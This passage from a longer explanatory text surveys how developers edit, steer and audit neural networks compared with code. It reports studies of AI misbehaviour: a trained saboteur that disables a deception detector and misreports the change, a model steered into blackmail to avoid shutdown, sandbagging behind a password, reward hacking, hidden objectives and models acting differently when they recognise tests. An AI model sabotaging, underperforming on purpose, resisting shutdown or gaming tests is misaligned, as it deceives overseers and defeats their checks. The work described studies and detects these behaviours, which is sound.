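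Later work has looked for the shared cause inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a feature linked to immoral characters in the model's original training text, and could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by changing that feature. In their account, the model learns to play a kind of character it had already learned from that text. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could return to playing such a character once its safety training weakens. In both, training on narrow examples changes something that many behaviours share.

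Wide generalisation can also be useful when the behaviour that spreads is good. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved scores on that test but not the results of separate audits.

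The two studies are consistent if a model learns whatever best explains its examples. Cases that resemble a test can teach it to recognise the test, while advice that gives reasons contains more information about what the developers want in other situations. Developers therefore control an edit by training mainly through the examples they choose. But they cannot calculate beforehand how far the edit will extend, so they have to train the model and then test it on situations the examples did not cover.

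### Steering the activations

A developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Activation steering* strengthens or weakens a chosen direction in the activations while the model runs. Turning it off restores the original model exactly, whereas doing the same after fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights.

Choosing which direction to edit is difficult. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports preliminary results from a model asked for the colour of grass. Two of the model's features responded to green things and seemed to favour the word "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature feeds into later features that deal with the codes web pages use for colours. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

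The researchers then tested whether knowing what a feature feeds into helps predict its effect. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group changed the model's answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. When Opus was given only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, the right feature's average score was 0.457, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Adding the words that each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355, which is still closer to guessing than to perfect.

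The same team applied the method to features related to desperation. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 discovers that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the desperation features made it resort to blackmail. Strengthening the other candidates did not, and their connections suggested that they were related to talking about desperation rather than acting on it.

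Steering also has the overlap problem seen with the two Seattle landmarks. Whenever steering is on, adding a direction to the activations changes every later calculation that uses an overlapping direction. A developer can limit this by steering only in certain situations, but then has to write or train something that recognises those situations.

### Keeping changeable facts outside the model

The simplest way to update a fact is often to put it in the text the model reads before the question and leave the weights unchanged. Cohen and colleagues found that this beat the weight-editing methods they tested on RippleEdits. A model that reads "Messi plays for Inter Miami" can combine it with what it knows about Inter Miami, which it can't reliably do with a fact edited into one layer.

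Products usually do this with *retrieval*: a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compared methods on RippleEdits using the same edits for each. With Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval scored 0.44, AlphaEdit 0.17 and ROME 0.15. The method the paper had set out to propose scored 0.29. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that retrieval held up after a single edit and after a long series of edits. This makes sense because adding a document does not change the model or the other documents.

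Documents and written instructions have many of the properties that made the lane-keeping rule easy to maintain. A person can read an entry, correct it, copy it to another system, search for everything that mentions it, and delete it. An entry can also include the reason for it, which MYCIN's rule about tetracycline did not.

The score of 0.44 shows how much still depends on the weights. As Baser and colleagues point out, the search has to find the right passage, the passage has to be correct, and the model has to interpret it properly. The old fact also remains in the weights, so the model may fall back on it when the search finds nothing. Retrieval also works only for knowledge that someone can put into words. A hospital can keep its drug guidelines in a document and update them the same afternoon they change, but it cannot do that with the skill of recognising a gram-negative rod under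 a microscope. If a network has learned that skill slightly wrong, someone has to change the weights to correct it.

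## Auditing: what can be checked in code and in weights

Someone has to discover that a network misreads some of its slides before anyone can correct it. Auditing the lane-keeping rule took only a little algebra because the rule was one line with two inputs. Most software is far longer, but its parts have names, and a person can say what each one is for. Methods for auditing code depend heavily on this.

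### How engineers audit code

The most common methods of checking code are reading and testing. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024) describes a person going through the program line by line, or running it and comparing the results with what it should do. Readers overlook mistakes, and testers can't try every input. According to Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*, most testing can show that a program has defects but not that it has none.

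Makers of critical aircraft software also have to *trace* it. Under DO-178C, the standard that aviation regulators accept, they link every requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and link the code back to the requirements. They also record which code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose and has to come out. Tracing can therefore uncover program behavior that nobody asked for, which ordinary tests rarely do.

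The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows why it matters to trace code to its requirements. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Pour repérer des bugs dans des logiciels sensibles*, the guidance computers reused code from Ariane 4 that stored a value as a 16-bit whole number. A sensor reading did not fit, the computers wrongly registered the rocket as off course, and it destroyed itself after 36 seconds, at a cost of about €500 million. The official inquiry found that the failing calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff, so anyone who had tried to trace it to a requirement for the flight would have found none.

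Reading all of a system's code is often impractical. Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports that a pacemaker has over 80,000 lines of code and an MRI scanner over 7 million. At a careful pace of 200 lines an hour, one person would need over 400 hours to read the pacemaker's code and more than 17 working years to read the scanner's.

### Proving that code is correct

For small programs, engineers can replace testing with a mathematical proof that covers every input. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls what memory and devices other programs may use. In 2009, Klein and colleagues published a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C behave as a formal specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and a proof-checking program verified each step. The work took about 20 person-years, including developing the tools, and uncovered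 more than a hundred bugs that testing had missed.

Formal verification offers real protection. Brookings describes a test in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited expert hackers to attack a helicopter running formally verified software, including seL4. The hackers never gained control of the helicopter. But a proof shows only that code meets its specification, and only if its assumptions about the hardware hold. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* (2026) that somebody first has to write down how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it.

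Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, sets a more basic limit. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever deletes a file. For any program P that does not touch files, we could write a new program that runs P and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

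The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, especially ones written to be provable, as seL4 was. It also doesn't apply to a network that processes one input of fixed size, because such a network always finishes and has a finite number of possible inputs. But a checker could not try them all. NVIDIA's steering network, for example, takes a colour picture of 66 by 200 pixels, and there are more than 10^95,000 possible pictures of that size.

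### Code that nobody reads

Being able to inspect code helps only if someone does, and AI systems now write code faster than people read it. In a survey published in January 2026 by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project.

For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic trained versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work. In a test, one of these models had to fix a program that kept running out of memory while monitoring AI outputs for signs of deception. It rewrote the functions that load the warning patterns so that they returned empty lists, then reported that it had simplified the detector and that the service should restart. A programmer could tell from the new functions, but not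 from the report, that the detector no longer detected anything.

People can sometimes trust code that nobody has read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of the proof language Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, no human could check it, but a small program at the core of Lean did, and programmers have written versions of that core in several languages so that each can expose bugs in the others. thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Readers still have to check that the final statement is the hypothesis mathematicians meant, but they can leave the steps to the checker. Metz describes companies that want to verify ordinary software in the same way, in hours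 or days instead of years, but they will still need somebody to write the specifications.

### Proofs about networks

Researchers can also prove properties of networks. Katz and colleagues (2017) did this for an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which used 45 small networks. Each had five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, 300 hidden units, and about 13,000 weights. They proved, for example, that a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close ahead and approaching.

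The proofs divide the problem into cases. Each case fixes which ReLU units pass on their sums and which output zero, so the whole calculation becomes a weighted sum of the inputs, which is easy to check. But 300 units have 2^300 possible on-off patterns, about 2 × 10^90, so the method has to split a unit into cases only when necessary. Later tools handle networks with millions of weights, compared with billions in language models, but they mostly prove a narrower property, that no tiny change to one particular picture will change the network's answer.

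Besides the network's size, verification is limited by the need to state the property being checked. Katz and colleagues could state theirs because distance and direction were inputs to the network. Nobody can write a formula over pixels that means "there is a pedestrian ahead", and such a formula would make a network for finding pedestrians unnecessary. When people teach a skill by demonstration because they can't state it, they can't write a specification for it either.

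Tracing requirements to weights fails for a similar reason, since no requirement corresponds to a particular weight. Test coverage is also uninformative, because every input uses nearly all the weights and so a single test would cover almost the whole network.

### Testing behaviour

So developers mostly audit networks by running them. By the same arithmetic that limited cloning errors, an auditor who finds no problem in 3,000 random tests can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than one input in a thousand. A model that answers a billion questions a day could still give nearly a million bad answers daily.

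The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that single-prompt tests may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model may refuse a harmful request at first but comply after the user rephrases it repeatedly.

A capable model can also recognise a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at noticing tests and then chose the most ethical action. When Anthropic's researchers used activation steering to weaken the model's representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The true rate may be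 higher, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if secure digital signatures exist, someone who controls a model's training can plant a behaviour that no efficient tester can find from the model's outputs alone. An auditor who suspects the developer therefore can't rely only on tests. The proof does not show that such behaviours arise by accident.

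### Probes and sparse autoencoders

An auditor with access to the activations can train a probe, as researchers did to read the Othello board out of a network. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the simplest version, which averages the activations of, say, three neurons over many texts about cats. If the averages are 0.8, 0 and 0.35, they define a direction, and the probe scores a new text by multiplying each neuron's activation by its average and adding the results. Activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.35 ≈ 0.83, and activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 score 0.08.

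Since this takes so little computation, developers can run probes during a model's everyday work. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating and says its probes can detect it in real time and at scale. But auditors can only build probes for things they have thought of, and they need examples to train them. A probe can also learn to rely on something that merely accompanied those examples, as ALVINN did with the grass.

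An auditor can use a *sparse autoencoder* to look for features without naming them beforehand. It is a second network that turns a list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original from it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied the Pythia language models this way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using lists 64 times as long as the originals, with only 32 non-zero entries at a time. For the largest model, which has 4,096 activations at each layer, that makes 262,144 possible features. A language model then describes each feature from the texts that activate it. Researchers score a description by testing how well a language model can use it to tell words that activated the feature from words that did not.

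Heap and colleagues ran the same procedure on copies of the models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings the scores were about as good as for the trained models, although the gap was wider for small models. The scores fell close to chance only in a control that used the trained model but replaced the code for each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

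A sparse autoencoder can find a "dog" feature even in a random network, which has learned nothing about dogs, because the network still responds consistently to the word "dog". Features from trained models, unlike those from random networks, became less tied to single words in later layers, but the usual scores did not capture this difference. So a high score does not show that a feature reflects something the network has learned.

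Nanda's team worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024 and thinks its progress was slow because it mainly measured how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations. The autoencoders disappointed on practical tasks. The team had expected probes built on their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapping the same model got different features, and a feature labelled "God" might fire on any vaguely religious text.

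### Tracing a computation

Researchers use *circuit tracing* to try to show how features produce an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the feed-forward parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a second network trained to imitate them using readable features. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthened which others.

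When researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas, which promoted "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step. Such evidence is closer to tracing code than anything a probe provides, because it shows the steps as well as the result.

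The researchers estimated that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph describes a stand-in for the model, with error terms where the two differ, and does not explain why the model attended to the tokens it did. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so an auditor who understands how the model found the capital of Texas does not yet know how it finds the capital of France.

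### Turning activations into text

Newer tools translate activations directly into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately, so the description has to contain information about it.

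Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these cases by other methods.

The training doesn't reward the descriptions for being true or even readable. Two copies of one model could use a word in a private way and still rebuild the activation accurately. In the team's evaluations, the descriptions did become more informative as training went on. But *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the descriptions may include thoughts the model never had. An auditor should therefore treat them as leads to confirm, as Anthropic's team did.

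### Hunting for planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how well audits work by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a model trained to seek high scores from a *reward model*, the network that scores answers during reinforcement learning. They first trained the model on documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that contain certain irrelevant details, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and conceal this objective. The model also began to exploit flaws that it had seen only in the documents.

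Four teams looked for the hidden objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and they found it using sparse autoencoders, tricks for getting the model to reveal itself, and searches of the data. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) emphasises how heavily the successful teams relied on the data, which contained the documents about the flaws. They succeeded partly by reading text, which is the most inspectable part of the system.

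Outside auditors' checks depend on the access they get. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. The agreements provide access to model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. thezvi welcomes this but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

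People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can play it repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on early guesses. The rate rose to 42% when a separate process combined the findings of many agents working in parallel. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse elsewhere.

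*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test built from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and succeeded if at least one of its ten final guesses was right. The researchers gave the agent different tools to see which helped.

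| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Share of investigations that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| An auxiliary model that writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| An auxiliary model that gets the target to write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| An auxiliary model that writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
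| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best auditing tools don't use the weights or activations. One of them exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everybody else. When the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditing agent then compared how the model treated staff from different laboratories.

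Some tools for looking inside the model did help on particular targets. In one group of models, sparse autoencoders raised the detection of a bias against AI regulation from one attempt in 16 to eight in 16. But the agent often failed to use good evidence. For instance, when it was given a feature about the format of programming contests, it did not guess that the model was cheating on programming tests.

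The honesty-steering result depended on how well the researchers had built the tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better version found 83–91% of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench models trained on documents, compared with 35–39% for the original and 42–44% without steering. This reverses the ranking of steering and no steering for those models, but does not show that the better version works on the other AuditBench models.

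The agent's success depended as much on how a model had learned its behaviour as on the tools, and behaviour learned from written descriptions was easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on documents that described the behaviour and half on conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of models trained on documents with the weaker method, and in 22.2% of investigations of models trained on demonstrations with the stronger one. Models trained on documents also confessed more often. A model that has read a description can probably repeat some of it, whereas a model trained on demonstrations has never seen the behaviour described.

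### When the model hides what it can do

An audit can also fail by flagging a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run at the UK AI Security Institute about *sandbagging*, when a model performs worse on a test than it could. One team produced five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

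The auditors had 160 person-hours to test five models, read their answers and probe their activations. They classified only one correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers (models that deliberately underperform) and flagging all three harmless models. Sandbaggers trained to imitate a weaker model's answers looked just like a weaker model. A probe for deception identified one sandbagger across many tasks, but it also fired on double negatives in harmless models.

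In a second round, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers and exposed the one the auditors had missed. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the auditors still got only two of the five right. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging, but not as a reliable way to detect it. With so few models and one team of auditors, the game can't show how often audits like this would fail.

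*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also uses training as a test. Kane and colleagues fine-tune the suspect model on examples of a behaviour, but let training change only 3–25% of the weights in a LoRA adapter. This reveals whether the model already had the behaviour in some situation the auditor never tried, presumably because such a model needs only a small change to show it. The method worked on planted behaviours and also found natural ones in open models with 27–35 billion weights. An auditor still has to guess the behaviour, though not the situation that triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

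Audits work much better on models that don't try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues tested Anthropic's usual pre-release audit on their three saboteurs and two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a researcher who reviewed the results correctly identified all five models within two hours.

The agent alone caught only one of the saboteurs. It usually flagged individual conversations correctly, including ones where a model said it intended to sabotage Anthropic, but these were lost in its overall summaries and average scores. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations, so this audit, like a code review, depended on someone reading the text.

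### How much understanding to aim for

The mixed record of these tools has changed their makers' goals. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls *pragmatic interpretability*. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on tasks with a clear outcome. In its main example, steering Sonnet 4.5 repaired a broken test even though nobody could fully explain the model. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead.

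One commenter under the announcement objected to the change, arguing that people make the deepest discoveries out of curiosity and can't plan them backwards from their uses. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes in small steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more specifically that if tools that look inside a model have to beat simpler tools that don't, the work that survives will be whatever wins the comparison, even if it explains little.

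The disagreement about auditing is partly about what an audit has to establish. A game with planted behaviours can measure how often a tool finds the kinds of behaviour that researchers think of planting. It can't show that a model contains nothing else, which an audit also has to establish and which is why people hoped for a complete account. Nobody has a complete account of a large model, so for now the choice is between partial tools. Cammarata's claim that neurons are already readable has raised hopes again, but *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders do not know whether the methods behind that claim work on the laboratories' unpublished designs.

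Anthropic's interpretability team, which did the circuit tracing, announced a similar change a year after Nanda's. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading what models write is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without writing out its reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in real systems, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. The team already bases monitors on Anthropic's running systems on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

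## Getting readable programs from demonstrations and from trained networks

Engineers can sometimes avoid auditing weights by generating a program directly from demonstrations, as the spreadsheet add-in did when it learned to abbreviate "International Business Machines". They can also convert a trained network into a program, or constrain its training so that people can understand the resulting network.

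### Flight logs and spreadsheet cells

One of the earliest systems to do this learned to fly a simulated plane. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, modified a flight simulator so that it logged what a person did at the controls. This was behavioural cloning, but instead of training a network, the team gave the log to a program that builds *decision trees*. A decision tree asks a series of questions about measured quantities and ends in an action. A small tree for the stick during take-off might be:

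> IF the nose is more than 10° above the horizon, push the stick forward
>
> OTHERWISE, IF the airspeed is above 60 knots, pull the stick back
>
> OTHERWISE, hold the stick still

The tree-building program finds such questions by trying many on the log. Suppose the pilot pulled back at 50 logged moments and held still at 50 others. If asking whether the airspeed was above 60 knots puts 48 of the pulls on one side and 47 of the holds on the other, the question separates the two actions well, so the program adds it to the tree. It then repeats the search within each side. The simulator ran the finished trees as an autopilot, which had to follow a fixed flight plan.

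A tree that copies stick movements directly does not record what the pilot was trying to achieve. A 2003 successor, *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, described a method that learns the pilot's goals separately from the control skill needed to reach them. The resulting clone flew manoeuvres in turbulence and reused them on a flight path that also included new ones.

People can read these trees because the simulator supplied quantities that already had names, such as airspeed. Spreadsheets have a similar advantage because a program can split a cell's text into words and letters. The add-in that Gulwani described in 2011 became Flash Fill in Excel 2013. As an example of this kind of inference, suppose a user types "M. Curie" next to "Marie Curie", then "R. Franklin" next to "Rosalind Elsie Franklin".

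| Piece of output | Ways to get it from "Marie Curie" | Ways that also work for "Rosalind Elsie Franklin" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M | The fixed letter M; the first character; the first capital; the second-to-last capital | The first character; the first capital |
| Full stop and space | Fixed text | Fixed text |
| Curie | The fixed word; characters 7 to 11; the second word; everything after the first space; the last word | The last word |

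After one example, 4 × 1 × 5 = 20 programs fit. After a second, only two fit, and they differ only for names that don't begin with a capital. The method stores the options for each piece instead of every program, which here means 4 + 1 + 5 = 10 options. It then removes those that fail on a new example. This matters for longer outputs, because ten pieces with ten options each make ten billion programs but only a hundred options.

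The examples still don't settle how to handle every name, just as the driving examples didn't settle whether the steering policy would rely on the lane lines or the grass. But a person can find the gap by reading the two remaining programs. Both take the last word, so both will turn "Louis de Broglie" into "L. Broglie". Excel's Flash Fill loses this advantage because it fills in the column without displaying the program.

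### A coding agent with three demonstrations

A robot demonstration is harder to turn into a program. It consists of video and arm movements, and there are far too many possible robot programs to search as Flash Fill does. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct code, can look for a good program without trying them all. Kang and colleagues built their system ENCORE (September 2026) on this idea. It works in four steps:

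1. A fixed program condenses each recording into a pack. The pack contains the instruction, the arm's path and commands, a table of the gripper's openings and closings, and camera images from those moments and from sharp changes of direction. The program doesn't interpret any of this. It notes that the gripper opened, but not that the robot released a cup.
2. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 studies the packs using analysis code that it writes itself. It then writes a robot program from a small set of commands for taking pictures, locating things and moving the arm.
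3. The agent runs the program on 15 practice layouts and revises it. It never receives a success signal, so the program has to include its own checks, such as whether the gripper has closed on something.
4. The agent freezes one version, which the researchers test on 50 new layouts. The agent takes no part in the test.

Kang and colleagues tested ENCORE on 60 altered tasks from LIBERO-PRO, the simulated robot-arm test on which the networks OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. Half the tasks move the objects, and the other half change the instruction.

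| System | Success on altered tasks |
| --- | --- |
| ENCORE, three demonstrations | 96.3% |
| ENCORE, one demonstration | 93.0% |
| ENCORE, no demonstrations | 94.9% |
| ASPIRE, the strongest earlier agent system, on the same language model | 89.3% |
| π0.5, a trained network, with objects moved | 25% |
| π0.5, with the instruction changed | 1% |

The result for π0.5, a successor to π0, comes from ASPIRE's developers. The comparison favours the agents because they practised on each altered task before the test. Much of the progress came from the language model, as ASPIRE's published score with an older model was 71.7%.

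The demonstrations barely changed the final success rate (96.3% versus 94.9%). Kang and colleagues don't count this gap as an effect, because a larger gap in an earlier run shrank when they removed a notes file that the agents had shared. The demonstrations did change how the search began. With three demonstrations, the agent's first program succeeded on at least one practice layout in 29 of the 60 tasks, compared with one task when it had none.

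In one task, the agent had to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet, but the demonstrations showed only the middle drawer being opened. Without the demonstrations, the agent wrote 33 versions of its program, concluded that the gripper could not engage the bottom handle, and froze a version that opens the other two drawers. One line of that program lists the handles it will try and omits the bottom one, so anyone reading it could have predicted the result of 0 successes out of 50. Unlike most of MYCIN's rules, the program includes a reason for its choice, given in the comments, but the reason is wrong.

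The agent with demonstrations detected that the person had tilted the robot's wrist and pressed down while pulling. Its program tilts the open gripper by 20 degrees, rests the fingertips on the handle and drags. It then takes another picture and drags again if the drawer has opened less than 12 centimetres. The program succeeded in all 50 attempts. The 20 degrees and the 12 centimetres are named constants near the top of the file, so either is as easy to change as a coefficient in the lane-keeping rule.

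Demonstrations can also lead an agent to stop searching too early. In a task of putting a plate on the cabinet, the agent with demonstrations stopped after 11 versions and scored zero. The agent without them kept trying, found a workable grip and succeeded every time.

Demonstrations helped most where the instruction left out the goal. In a second benchmark, RoboDojo, an instruction may ask for a tower without describing it. On ten such tasks, programs written from three demonstrations succeeded in 95 of 450 attempts, and programs written without demonstrations never succeeded. One agent without demonstrations noted that "the manipulation is solved; the target structure is not known."

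On six RoboDojo tasks that need precise contact, every program scored zero, with or without demonstrations. The tasks were plugging in a charger, inserting a key, fastening screws, making toast, storing a laptop and hanging mugs.

### Later robot programs

The zeros don't mark a fixed limit for programs. In November 2026, *ACE-CaP-0* reported a program that plugged in a charger on a real robot in all 30 test trials. While developing it, the agent could ask a person to guide the robot's arms through the task and could test parts of the program in simulation at any time. When the agent could request demonstrations but had no simulation, its final program succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. With written advice alone, it succeeded in 18. An agent that received the demonstrations but refined its program only in simulation produced one that never grasped the plug, probably because the simulated camera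 images were cleaner than real ones. The team developed one program per condition, so luck may explain some of these differences, and its robot and task differed from ENCORE's.

*RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) needed only one demonstration per task. The system reconstructs the scene in a simulator and checks the copy by replaying the recorded arm commands in it. An agent then practises there and revises its program. Across eight tasks, the programs succeeded on 97% of new simulated layouts, while code that an agent wrote without practice succeeded on 27%. Sun and colleagues also trained networks on 100 successful runs of each program, but the networks did worse than the programs. A fine-tuned π0.5 reached 31%, and a Diffusion Policy network reached 50%.

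RESET also shows that part of a program is much easier to copy than part of a network. A second robot with similar arms reused 95% of the first robot's skill functions unchanged. Two robots with different arms or hands wrote their own functions, but they could practise in the same simulated world without a new demonstration. On four real robots, the programs succeeded in 80% of 280 trials.

### The parts nobody can read

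Every step of ENCORE's drawer program is readable, from the camera's input to the arm's movement. It converts a depth image into points in space, finds the flat face of the cabinet where most of the points lie, and looks for handles sticking out of it. Other programs need neural networks to interpret images. The available networks include SAM 3, which outlines whatever a text description names, and one that answers questions about pictures. One of ENCORE's real-robot programs turns a cup upside down, then uses a network of the question-answering kind to check whether the cup is inverted. A reader can see where the program calls the network but not how the network reaches its answer. MYCIN's rules similarly depended on a person's observations through a microscope.

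Programs written from demonstrations can depend heavily on extra information from the simulator. In *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software* (Kuroki, Kawaharazuka and Tang, 2026), an agent wrote programs for four simulated kitchen tasks from ten demonstrations each. The programs succeeded in 64.2% of test attempts, about the same as the trained networks GR00T N1.5 (62.5%) and π0.5 (58.3%). But the simulator also gave the programs the exact distance of every pixel and the name of the object it belonged to, while the networks had only camera images and the robot's own state. In a smaller test, the programs' success rate fell from 65.0% to 35.0% without the object names, and to 22.5% with camera images alone.

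A program can also leave the choice of movements to a search procedure. The programs in *RAPID* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) specify an effect, such as flipping a box by a certain angle against a wall, and a formula for scoring attempts. When a program runs, the search procedure tries motions in simulation and keeps the best. Reading the program shows what the robot will try to achieve but not how its arm will move.

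The agent that wrote the program is also a network that nobody can read. But the frozen program runs without the agent, so everything the agent contributed is in the file, which helps only if somebody reads it.

### Turning weights back into a program

Tracr compiles programs written in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) do the reverse, decompiling transformers trained in the ordinary way into RASP programs. RASP's operations mirror the parts of a transformer. *Select* determines which positions in the text a given position draws on, and *aggregate* averages the information at those positions. Other operations transform each position separately and turn the results into scores for the possible outputs.

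The first stage rewrites the transformer as a RASP program that calculates the same outputs. This requires substituting a fixed formula for the step that rescales the activations, which works well for some networks and badly for others. A transformer adds up the outputs of its layers, and each layer takes the running total as input. The program can be enormous because it stores each contribution to that total as a separate variable, so that a reader can trace it back to a letter or a position.

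The number of variables then multiplies with each layer. A network with four attention heads per layer starts with two variables, the letters and their positions. Each head adds a new version of every variable, which multiplies the number by five. The feed-forward part then adds a processed version of each of those, which doubles the number. The network has 20 variables after one layer and 20,000 after four.

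The number of program lines grows faster still, because each head needs a line for every pair of variables, one for what a position looks for and one for what another position offers. In the first layer that is 4 × 2² = 16 lines, and in the fourth it is 4 × 2,000² = 16 million. Adding two lines for each variable, one to define it and one to feed it into the output, gives exactly the totals that Huang and colleagues report:

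| Layers | Variables | Lines for pairs | Lines for variables | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 16 | 40 | 56 |
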